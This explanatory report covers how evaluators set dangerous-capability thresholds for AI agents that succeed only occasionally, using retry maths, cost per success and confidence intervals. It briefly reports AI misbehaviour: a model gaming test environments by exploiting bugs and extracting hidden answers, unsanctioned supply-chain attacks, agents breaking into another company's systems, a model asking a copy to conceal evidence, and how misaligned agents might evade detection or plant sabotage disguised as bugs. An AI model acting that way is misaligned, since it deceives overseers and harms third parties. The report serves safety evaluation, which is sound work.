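# Setting dangerous-capability thresholds when AI agents succeed rarely but not never

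## What is being decided when an AI agent completes a dangerous task only now and then?

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether an AI system can do things that would cause serious harm in the wrong hands, such as breaking into a company's network or helping someone make a biological weapon. Developers of advanced AI models run them, often before a release, as do government institutes and private testing firms. Many of the systems tested are agents, which are language models that run commands on a computer, read the output and continue, sometimes for hours, without a person steering. An agent won't do quite the same thing each time it gets the same task, so evaluators run it several times, and it may well succeed in a few attempts and fail in the rest. Large developers have published safety frameworks, which are policies that require stronger safeguards when a model reaches a stated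 level of dangerous ability. Under such a policy, someone has to decide whether an agent that succeeds a few times out of ten has reached that level.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a result of this sort in April 2026. Its simulation "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, that AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed it before. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts, and the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved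 version) of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

In the April figures, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten attempts, or 220 steps in total. Its three complete attacks account for 96 of these, which leaves 124 for the seven failures, or about 18 each. That is only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average, so someone who watched only the seven failures would have rated the two models as close, even though Mythos Preview had taken over the network three times and Opus 4.6 never had.

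### From a test task to a safeguard

Evaluators test for a dangerous capability with a proxy task, a safe task that stands in for the dangerous one. "The Last Ones" is a proxy for attacking a real company. A trial is one complete attempt at a task, which ends when the agent succeeds, fails or exhausts its budget. In this test, AISI set the budget at 100 million tokens per trial. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The success rate is the probability that one trial succeeds, under a stated agent setup and budget. Mythos Preview's 3 successes in 10 trials give only a rough estimate of that probability, because ten trials is a small sample.

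An agent's success rate depends a good deal on the setup and budget. AISI also keeps a suite of narrower hacking tasks, and in its time-horizon tests it caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over the years. Under that cap, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. When AISI removed the cap, it solved the sixth on every attempt too.

"Success" needs a definition too. METR (2026), a research non-profit that tests how long a task AI agents can complete, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the test environment, or used strategies that the task ruled out, more often than any public model METR had tested on the same agent software. The resulting measurement depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting that as a success overstates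 the model's skill at the task. In a hacking evaluation, though, finding a way in that the designers did not intend is close to the skill being tested.

A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a developer's framework calls for stronger safeguards. It concerns what a model could do to real people and networks, whereas a test score concerns a simulation, so the developer needs scoring rules to connect the two. The task cutoff is the success rate, or the number of successes, at which one task counts as passed. It might be one success in ten trials, or five. An evaluation with many tasks also has a suite cutoff, which is the share of tasks the model has to pass before the evaluation triggers and the developer has to act.

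The developer is deciding whether to impose safeguards like those OpenAI describes for its model GPT-6 Astra. These include new training that makes the model refuse disallowed cyber requests more robustly, a more conservative boundary for accounts that the company assesses as higher risk, and more context for its monitoring systems when users are high-risk. Such measures cost money and presumably get in the way of some legitimate security work, so a developer has reason not to impose them on a model that cannot do the dangerous task.

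The weakest step is probably the inference from the test to real attacks. AISI's range was easier to attack than a well-kept network because it had no active defenders, lacked defensive tools that real networks often have, and did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. But performance was still climbing at the budget of 100 million tokens, so an attacker willing to spend more might succeed more than 3 times in 10. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable systems by itself, once somebody had given it access to the network. In May the institute added that its evidence does not show when AI will reach any particular capability threshold. The developer still has to choose the cutoff to apply to AISI's measurement.

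### The same average from two different agents

The 3 of 10 is a success rate on one task, which is easy to confuse with the averages across tasks that many publications report. In the same April report, AISI found that Mythos Preview had a 73% success rate on expert-level "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model has to exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. That figure averages results from many challenges, with five runs at each. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, also compares models by their average success over 70 tasks, with five attempts per task.

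Suppose an agent scores 10% on a suite of that shape, succeeding in 35 of 350 trials. Agent A, which has a 10% chance of success on every task, could produce this score. So could agent B, which solves seven of the tasks every time and never solves the other 63. The figures below are arithmetic and assume that A's trials are independent.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate task by task | 10% on all 70 | 100% on 7, 0% on 63 |
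| Expected successes in 350 trials | 35 | 35 |
| Average success rate | 10% | 10% |
| Tasks with at least 1 success in 5 | about 29 | 7 |
| Tasks with at least 3 successes in 5 | fewer than 1 | 7 |

(A's chance of at least one success in five trials is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, and 41% of 70 is about 29. Its chance of three or more is under 1%.)

If one success in five attempts counts as passing a task, and passing a fifth of the suite (14 tasks) triggers the evaluation, A should trigger it comfortably and B will not. If a task requires three successes in five, and passing a tenth of the suite (7 tasks) is enough, B triggers it and A almost certainly does not. The two agents have the same average score, so a developer who reports only the average omits the per-task results needed to tell which agent meets a given cutoff.

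The gap between the agents widens when someone can keep retrying. Evaluators write pass@k for the probability that at least one of k trials succeeds. On any task in the suite, A's pass@50 is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, which is above 99%. B's is zero on the 63 tasks it cannot do, however many trials it gets. A person who keeps retrying with A is therefore very likely to complete any given task in the suite, provided they can tell when an attempt has worked, while B is useful to them only if they want a task it can do.

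Real agents are presumably mixtures of A and B, but a published average often doesn't reveal the mixture. Irregular, a firm that tests AI models' security risks, scored two OpenAI models on challenges about evasion. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average success of 52% for the newer model and 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model might solve every challenge about half the time, or it might always solve half of the challenges and never the rest, in which case the two models might solve different halves. AISI's footnote on GPT-5.5 and the six longest tasks is more informative than another average would be, because it shows that the model was fully reliable on five tasks and needed a bigger budget for the sixth.

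Even within a single task, an agent can fail for more than one reason. In AISI's July tests, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and run), kept pace with Opus 4.6 on "The Last Ones" as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI notes that one cannot tell from such a record whether the model lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or could not sustain a long plan. Repeating the trial may never help if the skill is missing, but one of the repeats might succeed if the agent only tends to lose track of its plan.

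### Able and willing

All of these rates measure ability, meaning how often an agent succeeds when it tries. AISI explicitly directed Mythos Preview to attack the simulated network. AISI has separately measured willingness, meaning how often a model does something of the kind when nobody has asked. In an evaluation published on 28 September 2026, it found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks that reach a victim through software or suppliers the victim relies on) in simulations more frequently than previous OpenAI models. Willingness doesn't always match ability, since a very able model may almost never act unasked and a clumsy one could in principle try often and fail every time. When the worry is misuse, the human user supplies the intent, so only the model's ability remains to be measured. From here on, this report discusses ability.

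Evaluation data can mix up a model's inability with its refusals unless evaluators separate them. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, occasionally refused AISI's narrow tasks, mainly those in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). AISI got round this by repeating the attempts. If it had logged the refusals as failures, the score would have combined inability with refusals, which anyone who has the weights can often remove. Refusal statistics can also be misread as measures of capability. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, which use prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% is the share of requests Astra did not refuse, and it doesn't show how often an attack would succeed once the model agreed to help.

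### Zero, all, and the awkward middle

Sometimes test results appear to separate the models that can do a dangerous task from those that cannot. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) describes tests on Zero Energy, a harder cyber range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route to compromise. With their cyber safeguards disabled, both models succeeded every time a run finished, whereas the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, with one further run lost to an infrastructure fault.

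Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists three caveats on the models' perfect scores: the simulated company had no security team responding to the attack, the goal was narrow, and a misconfigured router let the models reach protected services from a better starting position than AISI had intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the test does not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. But it thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks unaided. A perfect record on one target is very little evidence of how large that share is.

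A score of zero is even easier to misread. In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on operational technology, the computers that run industrial equipment. AISI cautioned against concluding that the model could not attack industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of the range, which had hardly tested its industrial skills. By the following month, the newer checkpoint had completed "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts.

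Zeros matter because developers use them to argue that a system is safe. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. An inability argument is a safety case, or part of one, which claims that the system could not cause the harm even if it tried. If that claim holds, the developer doesn't have to show that its safeguards work or that the model is well disposed, because the model has no dangerous capability for a bad actor to extract. The obvious evidence for an inability argument is a run of failures on a good proxy task, but such evidence can quickly go out of date, as it did with "Cooling Tower".

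An agent that succeeds three times in ten can do the task, but an attacker could not count on it in any single attempt. Disputes over Mythos Preview involved some of the same ambiguity, and test scores alone could not settle them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that compiled the public evidence on the model's hacking ability, reports that the developer thought the model dangerous enough to justify an initiative of more than $100 million to secure critical software. It says sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of benchmarks and had launched without any catastrophe.

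When a model completes a dangerous task in, say, 30% of attempts, its developer still has to decide whether to apply the stronger safeguards. Counting a rare success as a pass may burden a model that would fail against almost any real target. If the developer counts it as a fail, it is claiming that the model can't do something it has already done during evaluation. Which mistake is worse depends heavily on what the attacker loses from failed attempts and how much damage a successful one can do.

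## When is an occasional success enough to do harm?

An attacker who loses nothing by failing cares less about the success rate of one trial than about how many trials they can afford. Suppose each trial succeeds with probability p, and one trial's outcome has no effect on the others. A single trial fails with probability 1 − p, and all of n trials fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

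1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

which is pass@k with n in place of k. At a success rate of 1%, a hundred trials give 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The attacker reaches even odds after 69 trials and a 95% chance after 299.

If each trial succeeds with probability p, the mean number of trials up to and including the first success, m, is 1/p. The attacker always makes the first trial, and with probability 1 − p it fails and they can expect to need another m trials. So m = 1 + (1 − p)m, which gives m = 1/p. At a 1% success rate the mean is 100 trials, but an attacker who gives up after 100 will have had no success about 37% of the time.

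### What a success costs

The expected cost per success is the mean number of trials needed for a success multiplied by the cost of one trial. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* argues that evaluators should publish this figure next to the success rate, and estimates it by dividing the total cost of all trials by the number of successes. If a trial costs $1 and the success rate is 1%, an attacker can expect to spend $100 per success. Many attackers can afford that, even though a 1% success rate sounds like a lack of ability.

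Irregular gives results for two of its own hacking challenges, using a model it describes only as state-of-the-art. One challenge involved the incorrect use of a cryptographic scheme. The model solved it in 1.7% of trials at an average of $3.81 each, so a success cost about $224. The other required lateral movement (going from one compromised machine to others on the network) and a "1-day" exploit, which uses a publicly known flaw that the target has not yet fixed. The model succeeded in 4.16% of those trials at $40.18 each, or about $965 per success. Irregular concludes that evaluators should treat such challenges as "practically solved".

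For the challenges themselves, this seems right. An attacker who wanted a 95% chance of success would need about 175 trials of the cryptographic challenge, costing roughly $670, or 71 trials of the network challenge, costing roughly $2,850. Neither sum would stop a criminal group. The estimates may be shaky, since Irregular does not publish the number of trials, and the 4.16% success rate on the network challenge is about what a single success in 24 would give. But the estimates would have to be wrong by a factor of ten or more to change the conclusion much.

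The $965 may be too high. In the network challenge, successful trials cost $7.15 on average, because the model stops when it reaches the goal, while a failing trial can run for up to 1,000 iterations. If every success cost less than $10, an attacker who stopped each trial at $10 would pay at most $10 ÷ 0.0416, or about $240, per success. Prices also change, and Irregular gives the example of a challenge that costs $500 to solve today and might cost $50 in a year at the same success rate.

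Irregular still treats zero successes as a likely sign of a real limit, provided the evaluator reports how much they spent before stopping. Failure after $10,000 of tokens is stronger evidence of a limit than failure after $2.

### What retrying depends on

"Practically solved" describes the challenge, which resets after each attempt, unlike a real company. The price carries over to a real attack only if retries stay cheap and failures don't alert the defender or close the way in. The attacker must also be able to recognise a success, and the trials must not all fail for the same reason.

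Irregular argues that, for a particular kind of hacking, failed attempts do little to set the attacker back. A failed cyberattack can leave the target unchanged, unlike most failed physical attacks. It is often hard to tell who was responsible, and defenders have to pick out the real threats from a mass of failed attempts and ordinary traffic. The argument is plausible when attackers have many targets and don't much mind which one they breach.

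Recognising success is often easy in hacking, since someone who has obtained a password file can see that they have it. Checking gets expensive when an agent's failures look like successes. If each $1 trial produces a result that takes $50 of expert time to check, the expected cost per success at a 1% success rate rises from $100 to $5,100, nearly all of it for checking. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a harmless case from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. METR had six AI models look for further speed-ups. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to find some, but careful verification showed that their gains were random noise.

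Irregular's article does not discuss whether trials fail independently, although the formula depends on it. Repeated trials on one fixed test task are almost necessarily independent, because evaluators reset the environment and restart the same agent, so only the randomness in the run differs. Independence becomes a problem when a measured rate is used as an estimate for untested targets.

Suppose that one company network in ten has a weakness the agent can exploit, and that it succeeds there in 10% of trials. On the other nine it can do nothing. An evaluator who picks a network at random for each trial will measure a success rate of 1%. If an attacker uses the agent a hundred times against one particular company, the chance of at least one success is 0.1 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰), or almost exactly 10%, rather than the 63% given by the formula for independent trials. A thousand further trials would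 add almost nothing, because the remaining 90% of cases are companies that the agent cannot break into. For the same reason, the mean number of trials needed for a first success is not 100, since in nine cases out of ten the agent never succeeds.

The example is extreme, but any variation in the success rate between targets makes repeated attempts less likely to succeed than the formula predicts, because many of the repeats go to targets where repeating hardly helps. An attacker who doesn't care which company they get into can avoid this problem by trying each one only once. Each attempt then has an independent 1% chance of success, and the formula holds again. Switching targets won't help if they all share the same obstacle, such as a patch that every company has installed or a model provider that closes the attacker's account.

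### When an agent has to be reliable

METR has used much higher success rates as grounds for reassurance. Its November 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max considered two dangers, neither of which much resembles retrying a hack. One was AI systems that speed up AI researchers more than tenfold. The other was rogue replication, in which an AI system acquires and keeps money and computers and evades attempts to shut it down.

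The report relied on time horizons, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in expert human time, at which an agent is expected to succeed with a given probability. METR had GPT-5.1-Codex-Max attempt software tasks with known or estimated human completion times, fitted a curve for its success rate against task length, and read off where the curve crossed 50% and 80%. The 50% horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. The 80% horizon was about 30 minutes.

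METR argues that the time people spend checking an agent's work limits how much it can speed up research. Suppose an agent instantly writes code that would take a person ten hours. If the person then spends more than an hour reviewing and correcting it, the speed-up is less than tenfold. METR thinks that detailed review does take more than a tenth of the writing time, at least in some areas. A tenfold speed-up would therefore require agents that do nearly all the engineering with hardly any supervision, and people can't leave an agent unsupervised if it fails a fifth of its half-hour tasks.

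METR expects rogue replication to demand much more robustness than any model had shown, because the agent would have to carry out long, complicated operations while fraud-prevention teams and law enforcement looked for it. The report adds that agents usually do worse in messy real settings than on benchmarks. Earlier agents could solve hour-long coding problems and still make catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

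METR also projected six months ahead, to April 2026. Its worst-case 50% horizon was 13 hours 25 minutes, based on an aggressive reading of the trend and the possibility that OpenAI had models of similar ability in internal use 60 days before release. METR believed that most reasonable extrapolations from its data would stay below 20 hours, and it considered even a 20-hour horizon too short for either danger.

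The argument about replication seems stronger than the one about research, because parts of research tolerate failure quite well. Two leading contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun told METR that they had spent most of their time on ideas that did not work. An agent with mostly bad ideas can still contribute if timing the runs identifies the good ones. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found real speed-ups of about 1% and 1.5%, on budgets of up to $10,000 per run, while METR's very uncertain estimate for human labour is $2,500 per percentage point. The agents are poor value so far, but the limit is the cost of each success, not the failure rate as such. METR's argument about reliability applies best to work that can't be checked automatically.

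In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus makes a common complaint about time horizons, that 50% success is a low bar and a graph based on it does not address reliability at all. For rogue replication he is surely right, and METR's own case depended partly on how short the 80% horizon was. The 50% and 80% horizons can be very far apart. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR measured that model's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes, slightly shorter than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's.

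But an attacker who can easily retry doesn't need a 50% success rate. They would want to know the model's horizon at 20% or 1%, meaning the length of task it completes that often. METR fits its curve on a logarithmic scale of task length, and the curve is symmetric around the 50% point. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 80% horizon is 5.4 times shorter than its 50% horizon, so its 20% horizon should be 5.4 times longer, or about 14 and a half hours. This estimate relies on the fitted curve at lengths where METR had few tasks, and it may well be too high. On two software projects that METR estimated would take a human more than 20 hours, the model and an earlier checkpoint failed all ten attempts between them. Still, the horizon that matters for an attacker who can easily retry is longer than the published one. METR did not assess misuse in the report, so its reassurance does not apply to such an attacker.

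### What METR's 2026 readings changed

These figures were soon out of date. By April 2026, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon at about 12 hours, and *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the confidence interval as 5 to 66 hours. Marcus puts Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours. METR's worst-case projection of 13 hours 25 minutes covered only OpenAI's models, so a higher result from an Anthropic model does not strictly refute it, but does make it much less reassuring. The 80% horizon also grew, to 4 hours for Mythos Preview according to Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. That is eight times the figure that had counted as reassuring a few months before.

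In June, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted the model's cheating as failure, 71 hours when it discarded the trials with cheating, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement, and a range this wide can't support an argument that a model's horizon is below 20 hours. METR still did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research, but it based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in capabilities.

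METR's claim that benchmarks overstate what agents can do has held up better. Naam uses data from inside Google and OpenAI to estimate the length of real research tasks that agents complete 80% of the time. He gets about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figures for unclear instructions and broken tools. Part of the gap between these estimates and 4 hours probably comes from how task length is measured, since METR times generally skilled programmers and a specialist in the field may be up to ten times faster. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. The rate varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

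Time horizons also differ between fields. In January 2026, METR cautioned that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require an agent to operate a computer by sight than for software tasks. A replicating agent would presumably have to do many such visual tasks, so a long time horizon on software may be a poor guide to whether it would succeed.

The premise that AI hardly speeds up research has changed most. The 2025 report cited METR's finding, from early 2025, of little or no productivity gain for experienced programmers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reached a quite different result. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible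 range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. Outsiders can't verify much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Doubling the pace of model improvement is different from speeding up researchers tenfold, and it is well short of what METR feared. Staff told METR that research was advancing mainly with AI assistance rather than through fully autonomous work. So agents that fail often can speed up research a good deal when people are there to catch the failures. METR argued that unreliable agents could not deliver a tenfold gain, and that may still be true.

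Some failures look more like inability than bad luck. In November 2026, METR extended its tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Even if the true success rate were slightly above zero, getting a useful design by retrying would take a lot of work, because a researcher has to read every attempt.

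### Threats that forgive failure and threats that don't

Criminals who attack many organisations at once come closest to the conditions in Irregular's argument. They can move to a new target after each failure, which avoids most of the problem of correlated trials, and an alarm at one company rarely spoils the attempt at the next. For them a success rate of 1% or 2% may be enough. At $224 per success, $10,000 would buy about 45 successes on a task as easy as the cryptographic challenge. Attacking real networks with active defenders will cost more, and Irregular accepts that evaluations seldom measure how much more. The developer needs to judge whether the attackers it worries about could afford the expected cost, with a margin for those who have better tools.

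A single guarded target is different, because each failure may be the last. Irregular makes an exception for this case: a failed attempt can alert the defenders, harden the target or permanently close that path, so a high chance of success within a few attempts may matter more than cost. The repeated-trials formula needs only one extra term to show why. Let d be the probability that a failed trial ends the attack. The attacker succeeds at once with probability p, and with probability (1 − p)(1 − d) they fail but can try again with the same prospects. Their chance of ever succeeding, s, satisfies s = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)s, and so

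s = p ÷ (p + (1 − p)d)

The table below shows s for an attacker with unlimited money, on the assumption that trials are otherwise independent.

| Success rate per trial | No failure ends the attack | 1 failure in 100 does | 1 in 10 does | 1 in 2 does | Every failure does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 50% | 9% | 2% | 1% |
| 10% | 100% | 92% | 53% | 18% | 10% |
| 30% | 100% | 98% | 81% | 46% | 30% |
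| 80% | 100% | over 99% | 98% | 89% | 80% |

If failures never end the attack, the agent can keep trying, and its success rate affects only how much the attack costs. If one failure in ten ends the attack, an agent that succeeds on 1% of attempts will probably never get in, while one that succeeds on 30% probably will. Mythos Preview recorded a 30% success rate in AISI's corporate network test in April. But AISI did not penalise the model for setting off alarms, so the test measured how often attempts succeed and not how often a failure would end the attack. METR's tasks have a similar gap, since very few of them penalise mistakes, as METR acknowledges and Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph*.

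A careful attacker can sometimes hide the agent's failures from the defender. If the target runs software that anyone can buy, the attacker can install a copy, let the agent fail against it a few hundred times in private, and use only the working exploit on the real network. The agent can then fail often while searching for an exploit, though not during the break-in itself. This probably works less well for weaknesses specific to one company, such as a careless employee or an odd configuration.

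Laboratory work allows relatively few trials. Someone trying to make a biological weapon with an AI system's guidance has to buy materials and do the physical work, and may wait weeks to learn whether an attempt has worked. Suppose, for illustration, that a trial takes two weeks, so that there are 26 in a year. At a success rate of 1%, the chance of at least one success in the year is about 23%, and the mean wait is nearly four years. At 10%, the chance is about 94%. Being able to query the model cheaply many times does little for this person unless they can tell good instructions from bad before starting laboratory work. An expert may be able to do that, and could then discard any number of bad answers without testing them, but a novice would have to test each version in the laboratory. A 1% success rate can still be too high, because a 23% chance of a weapon that might kill thousands of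 people is much worse than near-certainty of a burglary at one more small company. The severity of the harm can therefore call for a low cutoff even where failure is slow and expensive.

The hardest case to place is a misaligned agent, meaning one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, running in thousands of copies. It resembles a wide net in the number of copies, but they all share the same weights, so a developer who catches one learns something about the others and can retrain or withdraw the model. If the copies make their attempts one after another, the table applies, with d as the chance that someone notices a failure and acts on it. An agent that succeeds on 1% of attempts, with d at 10%, has about a 9% chance of ever succeeding. If many copies act at once, before anyone can respond, the original formula applies again, although the copies may share a blind spot that makes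 them all fail.

In 2025, METR thought GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was much less likely to have carried out sophisticated sabotage of METR's evaluation because the model was generally unreliable. METR noted that the model's 80% horizon was unlikely to exceed two hours. Mythos Preview's is about twice that. By June 2026, METR also took some reassurance from detection, because OpenAI had caught and reported misbehavior by GPT-5.6 Sol, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal the evidence. METR would worry more if a later model showed far less of this behavior, since that model might have learned to evade detection.

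The first noticed failure also might not end the agent's chances. OpenAI says its safety and alignment work grew significantly faster after its response to the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which its agents broke into another AI company's systems. That makes later attempts harder, but OpenAI did not stop using agents. Some failures may never be recognized as attempts. An agent that botches an attempt to plant a flaw in its developer's code may leave what looks like an ordinary bug, and a developer whose agents often fail at honest work will see many of those.

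## How much can ten or a hundred trials establish?

An attacker's odds depend on the agent's success rate, but an evaluator observes only a count, such as no successes in 10 trials or 3 in 10. A wide range of success rates could produce the same count.

### When every trial fails

An agent with success rate p fails all of n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A high p makes a long run of failures very unlikely, so such a run is evidence against high rates. To turn that into a limit, the evaluator picks a small probability α, usually 5%, and finds the rate at which n straight failures would have exactly that probability:

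(1 − p)ⁿ = α, so p = 1 − α^(1/n)

The upper confidence bound is the highest success rate compatible with the trials at a stated confidence level, here 95%. If an agent fails all 10 trials, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. If it fails all 100, the bound is about 3%.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives a slightly high bound for ten trials (30% instead of 26%) but works well for more than about thirty. Getting the bound down to 1% takes about 300 trials without a success. An attacker with a 1% success rate needs the same number of attempts for a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, because the equation is the same.

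Ten failures are therefore weak evidence that an agent can't do a task. An agent with a 25% success rate would fail all ten trials in about one evaluation out of 18, and 25% is far more than an attacker needs if retries are cheap. For the ten failures METR recorded on two very long software projects, the 26% bound applies only to the average success rate over all ten trials. If five of the trials were on one project, the bound for that project alone is 45%.

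### One, three or six successes

When some trials succeed, the evaluator can put both a lower and an upper bound on the success rate. The usual exact method is the Clopper–Pearson interval. The upper end of a 95% interval is the success rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing the observed number of successes or fewer, and the lower end is the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing that number or more. The method is exact because it directly uses the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of successes in n independent trials with the same success rate.

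| Observed share of successes | Interval after 10 trials | Interval after 100 trials |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 31% | 0% to 4% |
| 10% | 0.3% to 45% | 5% to 18% |
| 30% | 7% to 65% | 21% to 40% |
| 60% | 26% to 88% | 50% to 70% |

(The first row goes up to 31%, not 26%, because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% for its upper end. Someone who wants to know only how high the rate could be should use the one-sided bound.)

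Claude Mythos Preview's 3 complete takeovers of AISI's simulated network in 10 attempts are thus compatible with a true success rate anywhere from one in 15 to about two in three. Ten trials can show that an agent is able to do something, but they give only a rough estimate of how often it succeeds. A single genuine success proves that the rate is above zero, though with one success in ten it could still be as low as 0.3%.

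The expected cost per success is just as uncertain. If the 4.16% success rate Irregular reported on its network challenge came from one success in 24 trials, the exact interval runs from 0.1% to 21%, and the cost per success could be anywhere from about $190 to $38,000. Some attackers who would pay the reported $965 would not pay $38,000.

Comparing two versions of a model is harder still, since both success rates are uncertain. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and the April version in 3 of 10. If the two versions were equally good, Fisher's exact test gives about an 18% chance that the newer one would get at least 6 of the 9 successes. The doubling is therefore only mild evidence of improvement, although there are other reasons to expect a later checkpoint to do better on average.

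By a standard approximation, an evaluator would need about 42 trials of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success rate from 30% to 60% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 10% to 20% would take about 200 trials of each. Few evaluators will run that many with a budget of 100 million tokens per trial.

### What one success in ten catches

One simple cutoff for a task, which developers have used in their frameworks, is at least one success in ten trials. An agent with success rate p meets it with probability 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰. The table compares this cutoff with one of at least one success in a hundred trials.

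| True success rate | Chance of at least 1 success in 10 | Chance of at least 1 success in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 10% | 65% | over 99% |
| 30% | 97% | over 99% |

An agent with a 10% success rate fails all ten trials about a third of the time, so the "one in ten" rule does not limit the success rate to 10%. An agent with a 5% rate fails all ten more often than not. The chance of meeting the cutoff reaches one half at a success rate of 6.7% and 95% only at 26%, which is also the upper bound on the rate after ten failures.

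The rule also gives inconsistent results. If a developer tests two versions of a model that both succeed 10% of the time, there is a 45% chance that only one version passes. The developer might then look for a change in training that removed the capability, even though both versions succeed equally often.

The rule will usually miss an agent with a 1% success rate, which may be enough for a criminal with many targets, but it will nearly always catch an agent reliable enough for an attack that allows only one or two attempts.

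### Error bars near zero

Many published evaluations use error bars based on the normal approximation, which treats the average of many outcomes as if it followed a bell curve. For an observed rate r in n trials, the 95% interval is r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n). If there are no successes, r is zero and the interval has zero width. Taken literally, this would mean that ten failures prove the agent can never succeed. With one success in ten, the interval runs from −9% to 29%, which includes impossible rates below zero, and its upper end is well below the exact interval's 45%.

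In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested the normal approximation, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples. They simulated evaluations with known success rates and between 3 and 100 questions, and counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 questions, the normal 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, and smaller samples did worse. Bootstrap intervals, which resample the observed data, also missed the true rate too often. If an agent fails all ten trials, for example, every resample contains only failures, so the bootstrap interval includes only a success rate of zero.

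*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) later found the same pattern. In its tests with 15 pass-or-fail outcomes, a t-interval (the normal approximation adjusted for small samples) contained the true value 72% of the time. On data from real evaluations, it did so 86% of the time. The Wilson interval, an alternative, contained the true value 96% of the time in both cases.

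Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals and consider Clopper–Pearson intervals unnecessarily wide. For 3 successes in 10 trials, the Wilson interval is 11% to 60%, while the Clopper–Pearson interval is 7% to 65%. The extra width matters less when testing whether a model is dangerous, since a slightly high upper end errs on the side of caution. The choice between these methods matters much less than avoiding the normal approximation.

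### What a prior adds

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that produces an interval containing the true success rate in at least 95% of repeated evaluations. This does not mean that there is a 95% probability that this agent's success rate lies in the interval calculated from its test. To calculate that probability, the evaluator needs a prior, which is a judgement of how likely each success rate was before the test. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the observed number of successes.

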